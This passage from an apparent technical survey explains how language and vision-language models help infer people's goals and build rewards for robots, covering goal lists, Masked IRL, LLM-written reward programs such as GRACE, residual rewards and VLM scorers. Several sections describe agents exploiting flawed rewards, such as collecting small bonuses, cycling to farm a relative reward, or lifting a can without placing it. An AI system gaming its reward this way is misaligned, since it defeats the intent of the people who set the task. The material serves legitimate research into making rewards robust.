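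This was a test of ranking answers to a question, so it doesn't show which method would give the best prior. Pairwise comparisons also produce win rates rather than probabilities. If each of 20 goals is compared with every other and every comparison has a winner, the win rates add up to 10 rather than 1. They give the order of the goals but not how much more probable one is than another.

Agreement between the four methods would not show that a prior is accurate either, because they all query the same model and could all produce the same error.

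### Goals that nobody proposed

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the goals on the list, so a missing goal keeps zero probability, just like a hypothesis that a designer rules out in advance. Importance weights can correct for goals that are proposed too rarely, but they can't add a goal that is never proposed.

Suppose the person guiding the arm is trying to keep the mug off a patch of wet varnish, but the list contains only "protect the laptop" and "bring the colleague a drink". The path is unlikely under both goals, with likelihoods of 0.001 and 0.0001. If their priors are equal, rescaling still gives "protect the laptop" a probability of 91%, so the observer looks confident even though neither goal explains what she saw.

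More proposals help only if the model has some chance of suggesting the missing goal. If each independent proposal has a 1% chance of suggesting it, 20 proposals will miss it 82% of the time and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. The model may also miss goals in a systematic way. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, and if every goal on the list is a stereotype, the person's behaviour can only be used to choose between stereotypes.

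In the multiple-choice test for the later version of GOOD, better ranking could not make up for a list that lacked the correct answer. In a second round, a model generated ten candidate answers for each question, and the correct one was not always among them. Accuracy fell to between 27% and 34% for every ranking method, including the pairwise comparisons that had been perfect before. A model that answered the questions directly, without a list, scored 37%.

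An observer can try to notice that a hypothesis is missing from its list by including a catch-all. The list of lunch hypotheses included a favourite cuisine "completely unexpected and unknown", which ended with a probability of about 6%. Giving a catch-all a sensible likelihood is hard because nobody knows how a person with an unknown goal would behave.

To detect when the right goal may be missing from its list, the first version of GOOD adds an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person without any stated goal. If this explains the person's words better than every other goal on the list, the system asks the model for new ones. In the earlier multiple-choice test, adding the Unspecified Goal reduced accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.2%. Open-ended SIPS proposes new goals after every action, whether or not the old ones fit. Both systems get the new goals from the same model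 that missed the right one, although by then it has more evidence.

Keeping a list of goals has not clearly led to better help. Ma and colleagues tested the first version of GOOD on grocery shopping and household tasks, with language models playing the users. Human raters found no significant improvement over a system that planned from the conversation without a list. At least one configuration of the later version matched or beat such systems in every type of task, but language models gave most of the scores. The user can read a written list, though, so someone worried about wet varnish could see that the robot has not considered it and add it herself.

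## Using a language model to write or narrow the reward function

The goal "protect the laptop" doesn't specify how close a robot carrying a mug may come to the laptop, or how much longer a path it may take to avoid it. A reward function settles these trade-offs with numbers. A language model can narrow the search for a reward function by picking out the parts of the scene that the reward should depend on, or it can write the reward function itself as a program. Demonstrations, or people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, can then correct the model's mistakes.

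### Marking what matters

Hwang and colleagues studied the robot task that the mug example comes from. The state is a list of 19 numbers: three for the position of the arm's gripper, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A neural network that can use all 19 will fit accidental patterns in a handful of demonstrations.

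Masked IRL needs an instruction with each demonstration, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers and returns a mask m, in which m_j is 1 if number j matters for the instruction and 0 otherwise. For this instruction, a correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The mask doesn't specify whether the mug should be near the laptop or far from it, so the reward network has to learn that from the demonstrations and from the instruction, which is one of its inputs.

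Training minimises L_IRL + λ L_mask. The first term is the maximum-entropy loss on the demonstrations, and the second is

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

ℓ is the instruction, and s^(j) is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The factor (1 − m_j) drops the components that matter. The loss therefore grows whenever a change in an irrelevant component, such as the person's position, changes the reward.

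A simpler option is to set the irrelevant components to zero. The difference shows when the mask is wrong. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the components, and GPT-4o wrongly marks one as irrelevant. Adding ε to that component changes the reward by wε, where w is its weight, so the masking loss is proportional to |w|. If the masking loss is |w| and the loss from the demonstrations is ½k(w − 2)², where k measures the strength of their evidence, the demonstrations alone would give w = 2. Minimizing the sum of the two losses gives w = 2 − 1/k, or zero if that is negative.

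| Strength of evidence k | Weight with the penalty | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0 |

The penalty works like a prior that peaks at zero, which good evidence can overcome. Deletion gives every other weight a probability of zero.

Hwang and colleagues simulated people who could like, dislike or ignore each of five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where every feature is ignored. They trained on 40 of them, fine-tuned on 30 others, and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. The same network without masks needed 4.7 times as many on average to match it, while deletion needed at most 33% more. Most of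 the reduction in demonstrations therefore seems to come from having a mask at all. They report a performance gain of up to 15% over earlier methods.

Masked IRL's softer use of the masks made a bigger difference when the masks contained errors. With GPT-4o's masks instead of perfect ones, deleting the masked components worked poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, whereas Masked IRL still beat the network without masks. Hwang and colleagues think deletion removed components that mattered.

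They also tested vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end, and looks for a clearer instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If the mug passes much farther from the laptop than it would on the shortest path, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". If two readings fit, GPT-5 returns both.

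This procedure makes the normative assumption that someone with no preference would take the shortest path. A detour made out of clumsiness would violate it. Some of the outside knowledge also comes from the designers. For example, their prompt explains that a laptop is low, so "away" from it refers to horizontal distance.

GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time in a test with six simple preferences. The table shows how accurate the resulting masks were.

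| Instruction | Share of marked components that mattered | Share of components that mattered and were in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant components but also a few relevant ones, and removing relevant ones is the more harmful mistake. With clear instructions, the masks omitted no relevant components. If deletion failed for the reason Hwang and colleagues give, the masks must have been worse for the more complicated preferences in the main experiment. The results for clarified instructions are also somewhat inflated, because training used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

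On a real arm, two experts guided the gripper by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Each method then selected the path with the highest learned reward from a set of recorded ones. Masked IRL's selections fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than the unmasked network's when it used GPT-4o's masks, and by 59.4% less when it used perfect masks. This shows that the reward ranks existing paths better, but not what the arm would do if it searched freely for a path with a high reward.

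Masked IRL suits tasks where the state is a short list of named quantities and people can say roughly what they care about. A camera image is not such a list, because no single pixel represents an object such as a laptop.

### Writing the reward as a program

Language models had been writing reward functions in Python for some time before anyone combined this with IRL. Text2Reward writes a reward function from a task description and revises it with human feedback. Eureka writes many, trains a robot with each, and keeps those that lead to the best performance, so it needs a way to score success. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this line of work for needing either human feedback or extensive search.

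*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes recurring faults in such programs. One is reward flooding, where an agent can keep collecting small bonuses without finishing the task. Another is misreading the interface, such as mistaking what a number in the observation stands for. In a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards, and 97.6% of the time after a language model had written a reward and revised it using training results and a list of common faults.

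The list may have contributed more than the revisions. Wang and colleagues also gave the list and a full description of the interface to models that wrote the reward only once. Compared with this approach, revising the reward brought no statistically significant benefit in six comparisons, covering two tasks and three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

GRACE, short for Generating Rewards As Code, needs neither a task description nor a score for success. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start with expert trajectories and a set of negative ones, for example from an agent that acts at random. A language model looks at some of them and writes a first population of reward programs. Each round of the search then has four steps:

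1. Pick a parent program, with probability proportional to the exponential of its fitness.
2. Give the language model the parent's code, some states that it scores badly and the rewards it gives them, and ask for a corrected version.
3. Repeat until there is a full batch of new programs.
4. Pool the old and new programs and keep the fittest.

Fitness measures how well a program r separates the two kinds of state:

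f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action in question. Suppose it is 0.25 everywhere. A program that gives expert states a reward of 2 and negative states −3 has a fitness of about −0.21. One that gives every state 0 has a fitness of −1.83, so the better program is about five times as likely to become a parent.

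The search can also collect new data. In the physics simulations described below, Sapora and colleagues trained a policy on the best program, added the policy's trajectories to the negative set and resumed the search. They repeated this up to ten times. Recovering one reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

The fitness formula does not measure how plausible a program is as an account of what someone wants. If several programs separate the trajectories equally well, which one GRACE returns depends on what the language model tends to write. The proposal distribution then acts as a prior, and GRACE does not correct for it with importance weights as open-ended SIPS does.

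The first tests used four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table compares the average returns of policies trained on the true reward, on GRACE's programs, and with GAIL, an adversarial method that learns a neural network instead of a program.

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 |
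| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 |

GRACE's three leads over GAIL are small compared with the variation between runs. It fell behind GAIL on Humanoid, which has the largest state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models reason poorly about such long lists of numbers.

In BabyAI, a set of tasks in small grid rooms, GRACE had eight demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. GRACE's success rate was at least as high as GAIL's on all 20 tasks. On 16 of them, it also matched or beat the success rate from training on the true reward, which is given only on completion. But GRACE's programs received exact codes for each object and colour, while GAIL's network had to recognise them in pictures.

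Sapora and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves, so that these could not have been in the language model's training data. That makes them the most informative tasks, and the results on them are weak. No method ever succeeded in sorting two balls into the right rooms. Agents placed an object between two others 9% of the time whether they trained on GRACE's reward or the true one, so the reward was probably not the obstacle. They opened the door that matched a key 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true one.

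Some of GRACE's programs had faults that the expert demonstrations could not reveal. For a task in which the agent must open two doors in a given order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. For the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues point out that one negative example, with the doors opened in the wrong order, would expose the first mistake, but someone has to think of that example or an agent has to produce it by chance.

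The AndroidWorld tests involved setting a timer and running or pausing a stopwatch on a phone. GRACE learned from 8 to 12 demonstrations of each task, and its programs separated expert from negative trajectories perfectly. However, the negative trajectories came from other apps, so a program that only recognised the Clock app could have rejected most of them. Agents learned from these rewards, but Sapora and colleagues report their success only as a learning curve averaged over three tasks.

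GRACE suits tasks with few demonstrations, a state given as structured data, and a simulator to practise in. It works poorly from camera images. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", which is hard to write as a program because "cat" is hard to define in pixels. They suggest letting the program call an image-recognition model to identify the cat.

### Adding a learned correction

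A designer may already have a rough reward and expect it to be wrong in places. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the rough reward fixed and add a correction:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

r₀ is the prior reward, which a person or a language model can write, or which IRL can learn from demonstrations. r′ is a neural network that learns from choices between pairs of short recorded segments. The model of these choices is noisy rationality, applied to the total rewards of the two segments.

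Cao and colleagues derive the method from Bayes' rule with a normal prior centred on r₀, which would add the squared size of the correction to the loss. They drop that penalty and instead limit the correction, r′, to between −1 and 1. This amounts to a different prior, which treats all corrections within that range equally and rules out larger ones. The language model's rewards also run from −1 to 1, so if it gives the best state −1 and the worst state 1, the correction can at most make the two equal.

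An alternative is to fine-tune the prior reward itself on the preferences. In a button-pressing task, success stalled at 20% when a reward learned from demonstrations was fine-tuned, but reached 100% when that reward stayed fixed and a separate network learned the correction. The fine-tuned network stopped learning because its gradient dropped almost to zero when the loss function changed.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues compared three sources for r₀: a hand-written formula, a program written by GPT-5, and a reward learned by IRL from 50 demonstrations. They gave GPT-5 a one-line description of each task and the simulator's source code, then used the best-running of five attempts without revising it. On four tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens doors and sweeps objects into holes, all three priors beat learning from preferences alone.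 GPT-5's program led to the highest success rate and the fastest learning.

On locomotion tasks it learned more slowly than a formula that only rewarded keeping the torso upright. The program for a two-legged walker shows why. GPT-5 had correctly identified speed v, uprightness and torso height as the quantities that matter, and it added them up:

reward = exp(−½((v − 1)/0.25)²) + 0.5 × uprightness + 0.5 × height score

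The simulator's own reward instead multiplies a posture score by a factor that rises with speed until the walker reaches 1 metre per second. Applying both formulas to four kinds of behaviour gives these values:

| Behaviour | GPT-5's reward (maximum 2) | True reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Moving at 0.2 m/s, torso 5 cm too low | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
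| Walking at 1.5 m/s | 1.14 | 1.00 |

Both formulas give the highest reward for walking upright at the target speed. But a walker that stands still already earns half of GPT-5's reward, and its first clumsy steps slightly reduce that reward while doubling the true one. Cao and colleagues conclude that the correction had to cancel part of the prior before the walker could learn anything from it. This explanation comes from reading the code, and changing the sum to a product and retraining would test it. Wang and colleagues also struggled with locomotion, getting no reliable gains from having a language model revise its rewards.

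The prior helped most when the feedback was poor. With 10% of the preference labels reversed in the button-pressing task, a method that used only preferences succeeded 16.0% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one that also used the prior written by the language model. With 15% reversed, the success rates were 2.3% and 48.7%.

Cao and colleagues also tried a prior with its sign reversed, so that it favoured the wrong behaviour. The robot still learned to press the button every time. The correction network receives r₀ as an input, so it could learn that lower values were better. On a door-unlocking task, however, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed prior than with no prior, which is negative transfer.

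Residual rewards suit situations where a rough reward exists and someone can compare many pairs of recordings. In most of the tests, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, including 5,000 for pressing a button. Five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and a hand-written prior helped there too. The experiments did not test a prior written by a language model together with comparisons made by people.

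*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses preferences to choose the reward program as well as to train the correction. In its example, a robot has to hammer in a nail. A search that keeps the programs that lead to the most completed tasks may favour one that mostly rewards the nail's position, and the robot may end up striking the nail with the handle. *CoRe* instead keeps the program that best agrees with preferences between recorded segments. But those preferences come from a vision-language model. If it has the same blind spot as the model that wrote the program, neither the choice of program nor the correction will fix the resulting errors.

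### What a person can check

A mask is the easiest of the three to read. Hwang and colleagues print a sample mask alongside the instruction "Stay close to the table surface". It includes the height of the table but not the height of the gripper, so a reward that used only the components it keeps could not depend on how far the mug is from the table. The sample may only illustrate the format, but anyone who knows the task can spot the problem in seconds. Even a correct mask reveals little about the reward, because a neural network decides how to use the components the mask keeps.

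When a reward is written as a program, the code contains all of it. GRACE's program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the first digits correctly, and 100 once all the digits match, even if the timer isn't running. If the request contains no number, the program assumes one minute. A user who wants the timer to start could change the rule about matching digits by editing a line or two.

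Reading code takes care, though. In GRACE's reward for Hopper, a comment describes a "strong bonus" when either of two measurements is negative, but the code lowers the reward by 2.5 points for a value of −1 and by only 2 for a value of +1. A reviewer who trusted the comments would have the reward backwards, so it is safer to run the program on a few states and check the output. Reward code can also be hard to interpret, a criticism that *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) makes of Eureka's rewards.

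If the r₀ in a residual reward is a program, a person can read it, as Cao and colleagues did for the walker. But the robot acts on the sum of r₀ and a neural network, so the program alone can be misleading, because the network may have corrected a fault in the code or introduced a new one. A reviewer can still compare the two parts on particular behaviours, such as standing and walking, and look for pairs that the network ranks differently. Such checks can reveal faults but can't rule them out, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that tools for inspecting learned rewards may create a false sense of security.

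## Scoring images and video with vision-language models

A reward program needs quantities such as the distance between a mug and a laptop, and a robot with only a camera doesn't have them. A vision-language model can instead compare the camera's images with a written description of the task. It can measure how similar an image is to the description, choose the better of two images, or score a video of a whole attempt. Most of these methods use no demonstrations.

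### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP, a model from 2021, turns images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its training on captioned pictures brings an image's embedding close to that of a sentence describing it. The reward for a camera image is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

r = (e_text · e_image) / (‖e_text‖ × ‖e_image‖)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward zero-shot, without training CLIP any further. A simulated humanoid robot learned most of the tasks they tried from short sentences describing them, and larger versions of CLIP gave much better rewards.

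Robot arm tasks have been harder to score with vision-language models. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's embeddings of five simulated arm tasks filmed from three camera positions, and found that they grouped by camera position rather than by task. While an arm was correctly pressing a button, the reward fluctuated and sometimes fell as the arm got closer to the button.

The MARVL method trains CLIP's image encoder on 500 pictures to separate the scene from the camera position. It also divides the task into stages and, in each one, keeps mainly the part of the embedding's change that points from the stage's start towards its goal. Suppose the embedding moves by (0.2, 0.6), where the first number reflects progress and the second reflects a moving shadow. Multiplying the second number by 0.1 gives (0.2, 0.06), so the shadow affects the reward much less.

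On eight simulated tasks, MARVL learned faster than earlier similarity methods, and on some it matched or beat the simulator's hand-written reward. But the earlier methods, and apparently MARVL, add the similarity score to a true reward for success. The experiments therefore show that similarity can speed up learning, but they do not show that it can replace a reliable signal of success.

### Choosing the better of two images

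RL-VLM-F (2024) has a vision-language model choose which of two images is closer to the goal, then trains a reward network on the choices. The network assigns each image a numerical reward, and the training assumes that the vision-language model is more likely to choose the image with the higher reward.

Scoring each image separately can't express every goal. In the RingWorld test, an agent must keep moving clockwise around a loop. If the loop has four positions, each must score higher than the one before it, and no four numbers can satisfy that around the whole loop. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two networks on the same answers. The absolute network scores the current image. The relative network compares it with the image from 16 steps earlier and gives +1 for progress, −1 for regress, and 0 if it is unsure or its answer changes when the images are swapped.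 The final reward is the average of the two. In RingWorld, an agent learned the task with the relative reward but not with the absolute reward.

They also tested how often ten models chose the right image, with 100 pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 70–91% of the time, depending on the task. CLIP was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it was right only 7% of the time for opening a drawer.

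Both RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L succeeded every time on six simpler tasks when using Gemini's answers. The table shows success rates on four Minecraft tasks.

| Task | CLIP similarity | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 59% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 40% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 2% | 29% | 52% | 58% |

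Each figure comes from only 15 attempts, made with the best saved version of each agent, which flatters every method.

An agent could also exploit the relative reward by advancing quickly for +1, drifting back too slowly for the network to detect, and repeating. Under potential shaping, the gains and losses around such a loop would cancel out. The absolute reward discourages this cycle because it falls as the agent retreats.

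A reward network can also learn the vision-language model's mistakes. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, borrow a remedy from chess ratings. Their system keeps up to ten images as candidate goals, and a new image joins the list if Gemini prefers it to the current leader. After each comparison between candidates i and j, the rating e_i changes as follows:

e_i ← e_i + T × (S_i − E_i), where E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_j − e_i)/C))

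S_i is the result, E_i is the result expected from the current ratings, and T and C are constants. One wrong answer changes a rating only a little. The robot learns an embedding space from its own unlabelled images, and its reward is higher the closer its current image is to the top-rated image in that space.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If a model picks the better image 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine comparisons is right 98% of the time. But if a model is right only 7% of the time, as CLIP was with the drawer, taking the majority makes the wrong answer even more likely.

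GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time across seven simulated tasks, compared with about 45% for RL-VLM-F. Part of this gap arose because Zakharov and Whiteson limited RL-VLM-F to GoalLadder's low rate of comparisons. In their tests, RL-VLM-F struggled to open a drawer and to sweep an object into a hole, but it learned both tasks perfectly in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which also used Gemini 2.0 Flash. GoalLadder needs a goal that is visible in a single image, so it can't be used for a task like stirring soup for a minute.

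A designer can also train a policy without a reward function. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed Gemini three frames from each of two recordings and trained a policy directly on its choices between them. Across four tasks, the policy succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 59.5% for CLIP similarity and 78.25% for training on perfect choices. But a robot with only a policy has no reward function to plan with when the environment changes, the same problem PEMIRL's unchanged policy had in the maze.

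### Scoring a whole attempt

Newer systems train the vision-language model itself to judge robot videos. Large collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, so *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure from them by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction is changed to "clean the pot".

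They added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot tests that people had scored. They then fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples to score each attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Such scores had worked better in their simulations than a learned yes-or-no reward.

Their benchmark contains 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with labels that people checked. The table shows the average distance between a model's score and the correct one for some of the 22 models they tested.

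| Model | All attempts | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

For comparison, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

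Without the manufactured failures, the smaller RoboReward model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Lee and colleagues conclude that these examples help the model generalise. However, much of the benchmark consists of failures manufactured in the same two ways. On RoboArena's natural attempts, the manufactured failures did not reduce the error, which was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. It is still unclear whether they help with natural failures on other robots.

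Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two new tasks with different sources of reward. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly beat Gemini on the monkey task. Its gap to the person on the drawer task is only two trials.

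Its accuracy varied a lot between robots, with an average error of 1.394 on one two-armed robot. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found that it also failed as a reward in simulated tasks. They suspect that training on real footage transfers poorly to simulated images.

*Robometer* (2026) estimates progress and success in each frame and also learns from comparisons between videos. *RoboJev* (2026) judges success and starts from a pretrained model. For some of the training data, it adds a penalty for moving away from that model. The penalty makes the pretrained model a prior in the loose sense, like the starting point in Liu and Zhu's method.

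### Why false positives matter

Suppose 2% of a robot's early attempts succeed, and a scorer correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 18 of the 20 successes and 98 of the 980 failures. Only 18 of the 116 rewarded attempts, or about 16%, are real successes.

| Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
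| 100% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 50% | 1% | 51% |

Rewarding fewer failures helps a lot, even if the scorer then misses half the successes, whereas recognising every success barely helps. The share of rewards that are correct also rises as the robot improves, reaching 90% for the original scorer once half the robot's attempts succeed.

Random errors slow learning, but successful attempts still get a higher average reward than failed ones (0.9 against 0.1). Errors that follow a pattern are worse because the robot can learn to cause them. If the scorer rewards every attempt in which the gripper lifts a can, the robot can get the reward without putting the can in its container.

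Gumbsch and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg. The rewards from a vision-language model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. But a scorer that gives no rewards leaves the robot with nothing to learn from. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also argues for balancing the two errors, and counts an attempt as a success only when Robometer's estimated probability of success is above 0.85.

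### Tuning the instruction with demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false positives with Demo2Reward, a method that uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to reword the instruction given to the scorer. The vision-language model itself doesn't change. The procedure has five steps:

1. A person marks the frames of each demonstration in which the task is complete.
2. The system makes a clip ending at each frame, so a 100-frame demonstration gives 100 labelled clips. Most of them show an unfinished task.
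3. The scorer, Qwen3-VL 8B, reads the current instruction, looks at five frames from each clip and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. Another vision-language model receives the instruction, a labelled demonstration, the scorer's error rates and five clips that it misjudged. It writes a new instruction.
5. The system keeps the new instruction if it does better on the clips, then tries another, for 100 rounds in total.

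"Better" means a higher value of

objective = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that correctly get 0, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that correctly get 1. One percentage point of true negative rate counts as much as 100 points of true positive rate.

In a task where a robot moves a can into a container, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01 × 1.000 = 0.749, and the best new instruction scored 1.000 + 0.01 × 0.688 ≈ 1.007. An instruction that makes the scorer output 0 every time would get exactly 1.000, and a search that finds one rarely moves on to a better instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times and keep the best result.

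| Task | False positives before | After | True positives before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

False positives disappeared, but the new instruction for the square nut also missed most successes. The original instruction for the stick task produced no reward, so the improvement there came from recognising successes.

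These rates come from the same three demonstrations that the search used, and could be worse on new attempts. The unfinished clips show only the early parts of successful attempts, so they don't include a robot dropping the can or knocking the container over, which an untrained robot will often do.

Training robots with the new instructions is therefore the more important test. On four simulated tasks from Meta-World, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% over the original instructions, and on one task it nearly matched training with the true reward. It also beat the original instructions on the can and square-nut tasks, even though it rewarded fewer of the successful clips in each.

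The test on a real robot used 20 demonstrations of putting a lid on a pot, 10 of them for tuning the instruction. After about 100 attempts, the success rate, averaged over three training runs, was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a true reward. The test covered only this one task, and the robot was already holding the lid when each attempt began.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried putting a demonstration in the scorer's prompt instead of using it to tune the instruction. That led to worse policies on the two tasks they tested, as did asking the scorer to explain its answers. Switching to a larger version of the same model didn't help much and sometimes hurt.

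Some of the new instructions don't describe the task as a person would. One instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, which is probably a marker in the simulator. Two of the three instructions for closing a box require the robot to lift the box off the table. Robots trained with the different versions still did about equally well, so an instruction can work in one scene without stating the goal correctly. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may stop working if the visual conditions change.

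### What the scorers know and miss

Vision-language models can recognise many objects and finished tasks from a sentence alone, as Gemini's choices between images show. Pretrained models also contain some information about the stages of a task. In one version of MARVL, a language model divided each task into steps and an image model generated an image of each step's goal. Robots learned faster but less steadily with these images than with frames people chose from the simulator.

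The scorers get little information about force. Demo2Reward's scorer receives five colour frames and no readings from the robot's joints or gripper, so it can give the same score to a lid pressed down gently and one pressed down hard. This is an inference from the inputs rather than an experimental result.

Side effects can also go unnoticed. Under RoboReward's rules, the score depends only on the final state, and several of Demo2Reward's instructions tell the scorer to ignore what happened earlier. A robot could still get full marks for delivering the mug if it bumped the colleague's arm on the way or knocked something over outside the camera's view.

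The scorers also can't account for whose desk it is, because they receive only images and a sentence. Two owners who give the same instruction therefore get the same reward, even if only one of them wants drinks kept well away from her laptop. The model's scores may also reflect assumptions about people, including demographic skew, and Zakharov and Whiteson caution against using such models around real people until researchers have studied their biases.

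An owner can add her preference to the instruction if she thinks of it and the model can judge the distance. Demo2Reward wouldn't learn the preference from her demonstrations, because it uses them only to learn when the task is complete. Demonstrations that carry the mug around the laptop get the same labels as those that carry it over the laptop, 0 until the mug is in place and 1 afterwards. To learn from the detour, the robot would also need a likelihood for the path, as in IRL.

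## Starting a reward model from a pretrained language model

The owner who wants drinks kept away from her laptop could also express this by choosing between two plans for moving the mug. Chatbot developers collect many such choices. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so its scores may depend on that model's training text as well as on the choices.

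### From next words to a single score

A language model has two parts. A large network turns the text so far into a hidden representation, which is a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next token. To build a reward model, developers usually keep the network and replace the final layer with a "head" that outputs one number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

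r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h is the hidden representation of the prompt and answer together, and u is the head's list of weights. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. The loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same score and 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher.

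Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this loss determines rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt, much as IRL does.

### Where the pairs are silent

Even a large set of pairs covers a tiny share of the answers a chatbot could give. The scores of all the others depend on how the training generalises. This is easiest to see when developers freeze the network and train only the head. A gradient step of size α on one pair then changes the score of any other answer, with representation h′, by

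α × (1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) × (h⁺ − h⁻) · h′

Training raises an unseen answer's score if the answer's representation points in the direction that separates the preferred answer (h⁺) from the rejected one (h⁻). People choose which answer is preferred, but pretraining determines how all three answers are represented. Developers often train the network too, and Razin and colleagues show that the scores still change mainly through the hidden representations when they do.

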